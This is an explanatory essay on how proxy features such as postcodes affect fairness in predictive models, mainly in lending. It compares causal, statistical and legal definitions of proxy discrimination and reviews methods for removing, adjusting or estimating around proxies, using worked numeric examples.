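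Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain when a feature does harm but don't offer a procedure for choosing features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven datasets that give one clue about where to look. The researchers changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of a disadvantaged group, in the training data only. When the task was to predict high incomes, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 8 percentage points with the original labels. It grew to 21 points when 20% of high-earning women's labels were changed, and to 55 points when all of them were.

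In an employment prediction task, changing every favourable label for the disadvantaged ethnic group to unfavourable widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points. One likely reason is that the employment features revealed much less about group membership, predicting ethnicity with an AUC of 0.68, while the income features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93. A model can learn a bias against a group only if its features help identify that group. Removing the most revealing features weakened the effect of the false labels, but it can also remove useful information.

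Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, start from features that experts consider relevant. They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created biased labels by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b points from women's.

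A common approach is to convert each application into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The embeddings predicted gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, the AUC was still 81.2%. To measure the resulting bias, they compared versions of the same application edited to look as if a man or a woman had written it. By their formula, the male version scores about −0.67 + 1.82b points higher, which is about 1.15 points when b is 1. When b was 2.5, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants.

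The model favoured women by 0.67 points when the labels were unbiased (b = 0). Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that correlate with gender, and that gender became a proxy for them. This bias nearly vanished when they added more information about applicants' past performance.

The alternative uses 396 measures that admissions staff consider important, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Language models scored each application on these measures. Adding the embeddings improved predictions of the biased scores, but the model with only the staff's measures predicted the original scores most accurately. It also selected the highest-scoring group of applicants at every level of bias.

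The test somewhat favours this method, because the researchers developed the measures with staff from the programme whose scores they treated as the truth. They also added a bias that depended only on gender, whereas in real admissions bias may also affect the weights on relevant features. In an example from Isley and colleagues, women do more public service and past decisions undervalued women, so a model may learn to give public service too little weight, even though it is a relevant feature.

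## Which uses of a proxy count as unfair under causal definitions?

In the arrest example, adding the level of policing made forecasts of offending less accurate, which is reason enough to leave it out. The decision is harder when a proxy makes forecasts more accurate but also reveals a protected attribute (A), such as race. The postcode in the lending example does both wherever housing is segregated. Several researchers have used causal models to define when relying on such a proxy is unfair.

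The fairness measures used so far, such as selection rates and error rates, depend only on recorded data. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove that no such measure can always show whether a score discriminates. Their proof describes two hypothetical worlds that produce identical data. In one, the attribute affects a feature such as income, income affects the outcome, and the best score uses only income. In the other, the attribute affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects another feature, and the best score combines that feature with the attribute. Someone who accepts income as a basis for lending would object only to the second score.

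### Proxy discrimination

For Kilbertus and colleagues, a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that people decide should not influence the score, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. They define discrimination through proxies because it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, whereas an experimenter can easily change the name on an application. A score is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy:

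P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Suppose living in the north now raises income (X) by 2 points because better-paid jobs are nearby. Group 1 also earns 1 point less than group 0 for other reasons. The two groups are the same size.

- P := 1 (north) with probability 0.8 if A = 0 and 0.2 if A = 1, otherwise 0 (south)
- X := 2P − A + chance

The lender's score is Ŷ = aP + bX. Substituting the equation for X gives Ŷ = (a + 2b)P − bA + b × chance. Moving an applicant leaves the score unchanged only if a = −2b, which makes the score b(X − 2P). In general, if the proxy adds βP to a feature, the condition is a = −bβ, and the score can use only X − βP.

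Deleting the postcode sets a to zero and leaves the score bX. Moving north still raises this score by 2b, because it raises income. Kilbertus and colleagues show that deleting a proxy is enough when it doesn't affect the other features. Otherwise, the lender needs the postcode to remove its influence.

The lender also needs to know the effect of postcode on income, not just the correlation. Northerners earn 2.6 points more than southerners on average. Location accounts for 2 of those points, and the other 0.6 arises because more northerners belong to the higher-earning group. The table shows what happens if the lender subtracts the wrong amount.

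| Score | Change if an applicant moves north | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| X (postcode deleted) | +2 | 2.2 |
| X − 2.6P | −0.6 | 0.64 |
| X − 2P | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 2.6 points gives the smallest gap between groups but penalizes people for living in the north. Subtracting 2 removes proxy discrimination and leaves group 1 a point behind. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, since it accepts any influence of the attribute that doesn't pass through a proxy. Subtracting 2 can also reduce accuracy, because the score leaves out a northerner's extra income, which may help them repay.

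### Resolving variables

Under the opposite, skeptical viewpoint, every influence of the protected attribute counts as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap isn't evidence of discrimination.

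Removing only the unaccepted influence of a protected attribute requires data on that attribute. Suppose a lender treats income as resolving and also wants to use savings. Savings depend on income, but at the same income they are 1 point lower for group 1, perhaps because of smaller inheritances. The lender can drop savings and lose the information in them, or keep them and add 1 point to the savings of each member of group 1. The second option is impossible if the lender doesn't record group membership.

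Data can't show which variables are resolving. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) would leave the choice to a regulator. A bank would have to show a business need for each variable. For example, it could justify using salary by showing that its decisions would be so bad without this information that it would stop lending.

Accepting a variable as a legitimate influence can make a fair system count as unfair. In one of their examples, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so the system is fair. If the regulator accepts salary as a legitimate influence, the test holds salary fixed while it changes gender. A woman with a low salary becomes a man with a low salary and high impulsivity, whom the bank would reject.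 The system now counts as unfair, although it still approves every actual applicant.

### Proxies outside the causal graph

Chockler and Halpern object that a proxy doesn't have to be something the protected attribute affects. A parent's religion, for example, is a good predictor of an applicant's religion but comes before it. They therefore treat all causes of a protected attribute as protected too.

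They worry more about a second case, in which a bank's system might use social media data on which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects that choice, but the bank's own model treats the holidays as an input with no arrow from religion. Changing religion in that model would change nothing, so the system would pass a causal test.

They therefore add a statistical test. Features that the regulator hasn't accepted must reveal almost nothing about a protected attribute, either alone or beyond what the accepted features already reveal. The test has to cover combinations of features. If equal shares of men and women own pets, but pet ownership goes with a high salary only among men, then pet ownership and salary together reveal more about gender than salary alone.

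This test flags proxies that a causal graph misses, but it also flags real causes. If the lender could record financial stability and one group were less stable, stability would fail the test unless the regulator accepted its use. Chockler and Halpern also note that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator could exploit correlations that the regulator can't find.

### Counterfactual fairness and the law school example

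Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks about the attribute itself. Given what the lender knows about an applicant, the score must have the same distribution as if the applicant had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a) for every score y and group a′.

Here X stands for all the other recorded features, and A ← a′ means setting the attribute to a′. Suppose an exam score equals ability, minus 1 point for members of group 1. For a member of group 1 who scores 3, the analyst first infers an ability of 4, then changes the group to 0, and finally recalculates the exam score, which becomes 4. A model that uses the exam score directly is unfair because its result for this person changes with the group. Any score that depends only on variables the attribute doesn't affect is counterfactually fair, such as one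 based on ability, which is 4 in both cases.

This standard can rule out even a perfect forecast. Kusner and colleagues consider a world where prejudiced employers turn down qualified applicants from one group, who then default on loans more often. A score that predicted every default correctly would still be unfair, because it would pass on the effect of the prejudice.

Their main test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so they couldn't safely use any recorded feature. They therefore assumed that an unmeasured ability, which they called knowledge, affects all three results and is independent of race and sex. One fair model estimated knowledge from the recorded results. Another used the part of each student's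 earlier grades and LSAT score that race and sex didn't predict.

| Model | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Fair, unexplained part of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The least accurate fair model had an error about 6% larger than the model with all features. To test the two ordinary models for fairness, Kusner and colleagues simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did. These simulations assumed that the model with knowledge was true, so they can't show whether it is. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations in such a model are generally impossible to verify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

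*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied a different kind of counterfactual test to the same law school data and concluded that using this test can lead to different choices of model.

### When the inferred ability is wrong

A counterfactually fair score is only as good as its estimate of the unmeasured cause. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that a model designed to be fair under one causal graph becomes unfair in use if a hidden confounder links variables the graph treats as unconnected.

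In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their setting, counterfactual fairness means that people with the same ability get the same distribution of scores in every group. Their method adjusts an existing model's scores to achieve this. In simulations, they compared two kinds of error in the estimates of ability given to the method.

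When they added independent random noise to the true ability, their measure of unfairness stayed below 0.05. When they mixed in a feature that depended on group membership, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount, then levelled off. Accuracy improved at the same time, because the adjusted scores moved back towards the original, biased ones.

Suppose a feature equals ability minus 1 point for group 1, and the estimate of ability gives that feature a weight of 0.3. The estimate is then 0.3 points too low for everyone in group 1. If two people from different groups have the same estimate, the one from group 1 is 0.3 points more able, but the method treats them as equals. Independent noise also makes the estimate wrong for individuals, but it doesn't favour either group if ability has the same distribution in both, which Generali Lince and colleagues assume. If one group has lower ability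 on average, noise alone is enough to create a gap in average ability between members of the two groups who have the same estimate.

Leakage was hard to notice in the law school data. A neural network's estimate of ability contained a lot of information about race, and even the unadjusted model looked almost perfectly fair when judged by that estimate. The adjustment removed only about a quarter of the overall difference between Black and white students' scores. When the researchers trained the network to keep race out of its estimate, the adjustment removed 99% of the difference.

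The method did best on these data when it used the causal model that Kusner and colleagues assumed. Its error was then 5% higher than with no adjustment, while the error of a score based on estimated knowledge alone was 9% higher. But the estimates of knowledge used each student's first-year grades, which were the outcome being predicted. A law school wouldn't have those grades for an applicant, so its estimates would be less accurate.

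### Unfair scores from fair labels

A proxy can also create a gap between groups that isn't in the training labels. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) call this introduced unfairness. They measure it as the size of the gap between the groups' average scores minus the size of the gap between their average outcomes.

In their example, a music school uses an early test to predict who will pass the final exam. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude, which nobody measures. People with high aptitude pass the final exam 95% of the time and people with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time, whatever their gender, so the labels (the final exam results) are fair. But the early test is biased against high-aptitude women, because 90% of them pass it, compared with all high-aptitude men. Men and women with low aptitude both pass it 5%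 of the time.

| | Without gender | With gender: women | With gender: men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the early test | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Failed the early test | 9.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

When the model leaves out gender, its average forecast is 48% for women and 52% for men, although half of each group pass the final exam. Including gender removes this gap. This example is a yes-or-no version of the biased questionnaire, where adding A corrected the forecasts for both groups.

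Ashurst and colleagues prove that if a model's features include the protected attribute and it predicts average outcomes as accurately as those features allow, it never introduces a gap of this kind. The proof covers group averages, not individuals. Women who passed the early test get a slightly lower forecast when the model includes gender, and they may find that unfair.

The proof also doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions. If the school admits everyone with a forecast above 50%, it admits exactly those who passed the early test, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, whether or not the model includes gender. Cut-offs can also turn small differences into large ones. In another example, 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, and 80% of men but only 20% of women studied mathematics. The pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points, but a cut-off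 that accepts only mathematics graduates creates a gap of 60 points.

Ashurst and colleagues measured how common introduced unfairness is in randomly generated causal models whose graphs allow it. Introduced unfairness exceeded 0.01 in 16% of models trained to predict averages and 20% of those trained to make yes-or-no predictions. It can therefore arise without a contrived example, but results from random models are weak evidence of how often it happens in real lending or hiring.

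The same idea can identify a harmful proxy. Suppose reviewers rate mathematics and statistics degrees equally at 5 points but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. An auditor who had accepted degree as a resolving variable would miss the problem. Ashurst and colleagues would compare gender's effects, through the degree, on the model's score and on the reviewers' ratings. The second effect is zero, so the degree is acting as a proxy for gender.

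### A postcode that indicates both stability and race

The definitions disagree most about a feature that is a proxy for both a real cause and a protected attribute. Return to the original lending example, where the postcode affects nothing except the score. Stable applicants repay 90% of the time and unstable ones 50%. Suppose half of each group is stable, so both groups repay at 70%, but group 1 is less likely to live in the north:

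| Share living in the north | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90% | 70% |
| Unstable | 30% | 10% |

The lender could then use any of three scores:

| Features | Group 0: north / south | Group 1: north / south | Average score: group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Postcode | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.724 / 0.676 |
| Postcode and group | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

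If people decide that postcode is a proxy that shouldn't affect scores, both scores that use it are unfair under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, because moving an applicant north raises them. The result of Chockler and Halpern's test depends on the threshold. Learning that an applicant lives in the north lowers the probability that they belong to group 1 from 50% to 40%, a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation. A strict regulator would forbid the postcode unless the bank could justify it.

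The score based on postcode alone isn't counterfactually fair, because group membership affects where applicants live. If the score also uses group membership, stable applicants average 0.775 in both groups and unstable applicants average 0.625, but an individual's score would still change if their group did. Ashurst and colleagues compare averages, so by their measure the postcode alone introduces a gap of 4.8 points and adding group membership removes it.

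The argument for accuracy is that more of the lender's loans would default if it didn't use the postcode. If it has money for 500 loans and lends to the 500 applicants in the north, 410 repay, compared with only 350 if it chooses at random. The 60 extra defaults would hurt borrowers as well as the lender. On this view, which Manski defended for race in medicine, a model should include a feature if it improves the forecast, whether or not the feature is a cause. That would permit the postcode and probably group membership too.

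Stable people who live in the south bear the harm. The lender turns down 30% of stable applicants in group 1, compared with 10% in group 0. Adding group membership corrects the scores but changes no decisions, because everyone in the north still ranks above everyone in the south. *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019) treats this kind of harm as the fairness concern, because when a model uses a proxy, one part of a person's life can have consequences in another that seems unrelated.

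### The legal argument

American law distinguishes treating people differently because of a protected attribute from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a narrower form of disparate impact, in which the practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. In the classic case, redlining, banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods as a covert way of excluding Black customers.

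A firm can also do this unintentionally if the protected attribute helps predict something the firm legitimately wants to know. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership probably predicts claims because it reveals a family history of cancer. If the model also included genetic risk, membership would no longer help predict claims, so the insurer is using it as a proxy for genetic information. Membership would probably remain just as predictive if the model included race, so it isn't a proxy for race, even though Black customers pay more.

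The postcode passes this test. Northerners' scores are 24 points higher than southerners' when the model omits group membership, and 25 points higher among members of the same group, so the postcode is useful because of its link to stability, not race. Prince and Schwarcz wouldn't call its use proxy discrimination, though group 1 could still complain of disparate impact. Adding group membership to the model would raise a different legal problem, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race.

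Suppose that postcode does not predict repayment within each group, but group 0 repays at 80% and group 1 at 60%. If 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in the north, northerners repay at 76% and southerners at 64%. The postcode still improves the forecast, so the argument from accuracy would justify using it. But the difference disappears when the lender compares members of the same group, so Prince and Schwarcz would forbid its use.

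Their reason is that laws against using predictive traits are meant to prevent certain outcomes, however they come about. Without such laws, people with worrying genetic test results might struggle to find work, and women who report domestic abuse might struggle to buy life insurance. Accurate prediction is no defence, because legislators knew these traits could be predictive when they banned their use.

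Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem to grow, because a model that can't use a predictive trait or its obvious proxies will rely on less obvious ones. The problem is worst when the trait itself causes the outcome, as with genetic risk, and mildest when the trait only stands in for something a firm could measure. For example, if group 1 repays less often only because its members have less stable incomes, inferring race would not improve the model's predictions once income stability was recorded.

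Tschantz compares these definitions and concludes that no single one captures what people mean by proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues define it by whether the proxy changes the score, while Prince and Schwarcz define it by why the model uses the proxy. A lender can discriminate under one definition but not the other, as the first postcode example shows.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a legal article on admissions, lending and employment, suggests that lawmakers could cap a variable's proxy power. Guessing an applicant's group from the postcode is right 60% of the time in the first example and 80% in the second. A cap of 70% would allow the first use and forbid the second, as Prince and Schwarcz would. But it would also allow a weak proxy that improves the forecast only by revealing race, which Prince and Schwarcz would forbid.

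## Should a proxy be removed, corrected or kept?

A cap on proxy power determines only whether a lender may use a postcode unadjusted. The lender could also adjust the postcode to reveal less about group membership, use it to estimate each applicant's stability, or pay to measure stability directly. The table compares these options in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants in two equal groups, where half of each group is stable and the lender can fund 500 loans.

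| Option | What the lender must know | Loans repaid, of 500 | Stable applicants refused: group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the postcode | Nothing more | 350 | 50% / 50% |
| Keep it unchanged | Nothing more | 410 | 10% / 30% |
| Adjust it | Each applicant's group | 400 | 25% / 25% |
| Estimate stability from it | Each applicant's group, and how postcode depends on stability in each group | 410 | 10% / 30% |
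| Measure stability | Each applicant's stability | 450 | 0% / 0% |

The adjustment treats one in six northerners in group 0 as southerners, and one in six southerners in group 1 as northerners. Half of each group then counts as northern, so the adjusted postcode carries no information about group membership. The lender ends up with only ten fewer repaid loans, but the northerners in group 0 who lose their loans are picked at random.

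Measuring stability gives the best result for the lender and for stable applicants in both groups. It leads to 40 more repaid loans than using the postcode. If a default costs the lender $5,000 more than a repaid loan, measuring stability is worth up to $200 per applicant.

### Removing features from real models

A feature that clearly reveals a protected group doesn't always produce a large gap in errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* examined proxies mainly in combination with false labels, so it doesn't test proxies alone. Its results with the original labels are the closest to such a test. In the table, the AUC measures how well all the features together predict the group, and the last column is the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

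| Prediction task and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Positive outcomes in each group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, men / women | 1.00 | 41% / 40% | 1 point |
| High income, married / unmarried | 0.99 | 45% / 7% | 36 points |
| No reoffending, white / Black | 0.69 | 61% / 48% | 17 points |
| Employment, white / other | 0.68 | 57% / 50% | 5 points |

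In these four tasks, the gap follows the difference in outcome rates more closely than it follows the strength of the proxies. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, yet the gap is only 1 point. The reoffending data reveal race much less clearly and have a gap of 17 points. The original labels may also be biased, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proxies.

The researchers also removed the single feature most correlated with the protected attribute. This greatly reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people in the income task but barely changed the gaps between ethnic groups in the employment task, where the proxies were already weak.

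*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two common ways of choosing features. One keeps only those that best predict the outcome, and the other drops the protected attribute. The table shows how each changed the gap in true positive rates.

| Dataset (outcome, protected attribute) | Keep the most predictive features | Drop the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
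| Adult (income, sex) | No change | 9 points smaller |
| COMPAS (reoffending, race) | 5 points larger | 5 points smaller |
| Bank (subscribing to a bank's offer, age) | 3 points larger | 3 points smaller |
| Law School (first-year success, sex) | 2 points larger | 3 points smaller |

The F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds, changed by no more than 0.01 in any of these tests. The paper also reports accuracy changes of up to 9 points, but many of those figures match those for the gap, which suggests an error in the table.

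Monjezi and colleagues then tested whether such effects held under small changes in the data. They used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from each dataset. The algorithm couldn't determine the direction of some arrows, such as the one between sex and occupation in the Adult data, so they generated artificial data from each possible version of the graph. In one version of the Adult data, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 13. In another version, every removal they tried narrowed the gap.

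A predictive model learns only from the records, so two graphs that reproduced the same records exactly would give the same result. The reversals in whether removal helps must therefore come from the simplified equations and the varying strengths of the arrows in the artificial data, not from the direction of causation itself. Monjezi and colleagues also searched for the pairs of datasets that differed most, so they show that an effect can reverse but not how often it does. Their method assumes no hidden common causes, which rules out the kind of proxy in the lending example.

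A lender therefore has to test each removal on its own data. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes such a test on American mortgage records. The researchers removed one feature at a time, retrained the model, and checked whether the remaining difference in errors between groups was statistically significant. This separates features that a lender can remove with little loss of accuracy from those whose removal improves fairness but makes the model much less accurate.

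### Reducing what a feature reveals

Companies that find a suspected proxy usually delete it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for finding such features and a method for keeping part of their predictive value. The test measures proxy capacity, or how strongly a feature reveals membership in a protected group. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

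The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the income distribution, and finds the region where the group's share is highest. It flags the feature if

max P(A = 1 | X in region R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the company's chosen limit on the Bayes factor. A region's Bayes factor is the share of group members who fall in it divided by the share of everyone else who do. Fixing B makes the test equally strict for large and small groups. If the company fixed T at 95%, a feature would need a Bayes factor of 19 to be flagged for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

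In the lending example, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 live in the south, so living there has a Bayes factor of 1.5 for group 1. In the more segregated example, where the shares are 80% and 20%, the factor is 4. With B set to 3, the test would flag the postcode only in the second example.

Because the test searches for the most revealing region, it can find proxies that an average would miss. In one simulation, a group that made up 20% of the population was concentrated in one tenth of a feature's values. The test estimated the group's share in that tenth at 78%, although the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. In the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and Jamaica and Haiti as countries of origin as proxies for being Black.

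Sharma's second method adjusts a flagged feature by adding a correction that depends on the other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features).

A neural network or a set of decision trees learns the function g. Training rewards corrections that lower the group's highest share in any region and penalizes large corrections. Training requires data on people's group membership, but the lender can apply the correction without knowing a new applicant's group.

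All the simulated proxies that the test had flagged passed it after adjustment. When the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removal would have lost. Sharma then predicted which Californians earn more than $50,000. With B set to 3, the test flagged education because people in the census category "some other race" made up about 29% of those without a high-school diploma but 12% of the population.

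| Version of education | Group's highest share in any region | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.001 |
| Mild adjustment | 24% | 0.009 |
| Stronger adjustment | 16% | 0.008 |
| Removed | 11% | 0 |

Education probably affects income, so the test flagged a likely cause. The test doesn't use the outcome, so it can't distinguish a cause from a feature that only stands in for the group. Sharma discusses a Federal Reserve definition that does use the outcome: a feature is a proxy only if group membership explains its entire association with the outcome. Sharma considers this definition insufficient because, under it, the same feature could be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another.

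Sharma didn't measure whether the adjustment reduced gaps between groups in scores or errors, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Suppose group 1 is 1 point less stable than group 0 and scores 1 point lower on the lender's questionnaire. Half of all applicants own a car and half rent their home. Everyone in group 1 does exactly one of these, and everyone in group 0 does both or neither, so the two facts together reveal an applicant's group, although neither does alone. The adjustment can use them to add 1 point to group 1's questionnaire scores, after which the questionnaire reveals nothing about the group.

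But the lender's model also has both features, so it can learn to subtract the point again. Its best forecasts are then unchanged and still average 1 point lower for group 1. A simpler model might not be able to do this. The same reasoning may explain why the adjusted features kept so much of their accuracy. Testing features one at a time can miss the remaining gap between groups, and Sharma recommends that lenders also check the model's outcomes for each group.

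### Estimating the hidden cause separately for each group

If the groups really differ in stability, adjusting their scores to look alike removes useful information. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) instead estimates the hidden cause from a biased proxy. One of its examples is the SAT, an American college entrance test that people can pay to retake. Black students retake it less often than white students, so the same score can indicate different levels of skill in the two groups.

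The method, short for Bayesian Bias Elimination, has four steps:

1. Find data that record the cause U, and estimate how the proxy P depends on it in each group. This gives P(P | U, A).
2. In the new population, where nobody has recorded U, estimate how common each value of U is in each group. Start by assuming that all values are equally common. Then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each value is for people with a given proxy, average the results over everyone in the group, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.
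3. Use the final estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate P(U | P, A), the probability of each value of U for each person.
4. If one value has a probability of at least 50%, assign it to the person and compare it with the cut-off for a favourable decision. Otherwise, choose the decision whose values of U have the higher total probability. These decisions become the labels for training a new model.

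Each round of the second step calculates, separately for each group,

new share of u = Σ share of p × P(p | u) × old share of u / Σ P(p | u′) × old share of u′,

where the first sum runs over the proxy's values p and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u′ of the cause.

In the lending example, 90% of stable and 30% of unstable people in group 0 live in the north, compared with 70% and 10% in group 1. Suppose the lender knows this from a survey and opens a branch in a city where 54% of group 0 and 28% of group 1 live in the north. The lender starts by assuming that half of group 0 are stable. Under that assumption, a northerner is stable with probability 0.75 and a southerner with probability 0.125, so the new estimate of the stable share is 0.54 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.125 = 46%. Repeating the calculation with this estimate gives 44%, and the estimates settle at 40%. For group 1, they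 settle at 30%.

| Probability of being stable | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 67% | 75% |
| Lives in the south | 9% | 13% |

The lender's old model, which used postcode and group, was trained on a population where half of each group was stable. In the new city, it would overestimate repayment by an average of 2.5 percentage points in group 0 and 5 points in group 1. The new estimates remove both errors without repayment data from the city.

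They do require the survey's findings to hold there. If rents have forced stable members of group 1 out of the north, the method will underestimate the share of stable people in that group. The proxy must also differ clearly between stable and unstable people. Here the difference is 60 percentage points in each group, so an error of 1 point in the share of northerners changes the estimated share of stable people by about 1.7 points. With a difference of 10 points, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points, and with no difference the proxy would carry no information about stability.

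Better estimates don't guarantee fairer decisions. In this city, the method labels all northerners stable and all southerners unstable, so it mislabels 10% of stable people in group 0 and 30% in group 1. The method can correct the proxy's bias, but it can't add information that the proxy lacks.

BaBE did much better in a simulation by Binkyte and colleagues, where the proxy was heavily biased but had very little random error. The hidden cause ranged from 0 to 99, and anyone above 80 deserved a favourable decision. The simulation reduced the proxy by 20% in one group and raised it by 2% in the other. A rule based on the raw proxy approved nearly all deserving members of the group whose proxy was raised, but hardly any deserving members of the other group.

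BaBE reduced this gap almost to zero and was the most accurate of the methods tested. A decision tree trained on records of the true cause nearly matched BaBE's decisions when the new population resembled the old one. The tree became less accurate when the average level of the cause rose in the disadvantaged group, while BaBE adapted to the change. Two methods designed to equalize approval rates did worse, partly because one lowered the favoured group's scores instead of raising the disadvantaged group's.

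The test on real data covered 8,243 Black and white Americans from a national health survey. Binkyte and colleagues treated age in years as the proxy and biological age, calculated from blood tests and other measurements, as the hidden cause. Black people in the survey tended to be biologically older than white people of the same age. The proxy was too imprecise to recover each person's biological age, so BaBE only predicted whether it was at least 75. BaBE was more accurate overall than the two equalizing methods and brought the gap in true positive rates close to zero, while they barely changed it. Biological age is itself an estimate, so the test compared age in years with a better proxy rather than with the true cause.

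### Fairness for a guessed group

Adjusting a proxy and estimating its cause both require data on people's groups. Lenders often don't have these data, so many estimate race from surnames and addresses. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that poor estimates of group can make a model's bias look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the lender assumes that everyone in the south belongs to group 1. If scores are 0.82 in the north and 0.58 in the south, the average scores of the guessed groups differ by 24 points, while those of the true groups differ by 4.8.

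Sharma gives an example of the opposite error. An estimator gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it, and everyone else a 10% probability. In a region where 95% of people are members, the average estimate is only 86%, so the proxy test may fail to flag the feature as a proxy. Lowering the threshold can correct for this if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. The correction fails for a postcode, because the estimator uses people's addresses to guess their race.

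A score can even be perfectly fair to the guessed groups and unfair to the true ones. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove this with a small example, shown here with 100 people in each group and scores from 0 to 100:

| Original score | Members of group 0 | Members of group 1 | Guessed group | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 30 to 80 |
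| 50 to 75 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 30 to 55 |
| 75 to 100 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 55 to 80 |

Each person's guessed group is the more likely one at their score. The adjustment adds 30 points for people in guessed group 0 and subtracts 20 for those in guessed group 1. Scores in both guessed groups are then spread evenly between 30 and 80, so a cut-off of 55 approves half of each. But the same cut-off approves 60% of the true members of group 0 and only 40% of those of group 1. The guess is wrong for only 20 people, but they all have high scores, so the errors don't cancel.

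Guessing people's groups can also make a model unfair if it was designed to use the true group. In the paper's second example, a fair model gives 50% of each group a score in the upper half of the range. When the lender enters guessed groups instead, that share falls to 25% in one group and stays at 50% in the other.

Generali Lince and colleagues propose a method that uses each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of a single guess at their group. In their simulation, it brought the two groups' scores together, while a model that used guesses left a clear gap between them. The method still needs some data that records people's true groups to learn those probabilities.

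### A decision procedure for the lender

The lender can use the following steps to decide what to do with the postcode. Each step includes the result for the example in the first table.

1. Check the rules. If the law or a regulator forbids using postcodes, the lender must remove it. Otherwise it continues.
2. Check the label. The lender has records of repayment, the outcome it cares about, so it can continue. With a proxy label, it would first have to ask whether the feature is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions.
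3. Compare the cost of measuring stability with its value. If a reliable check of applicants' finances costs less than $200 each, the lender should use it and drop the postcode, because stable applicants repay at 90% in both areas.
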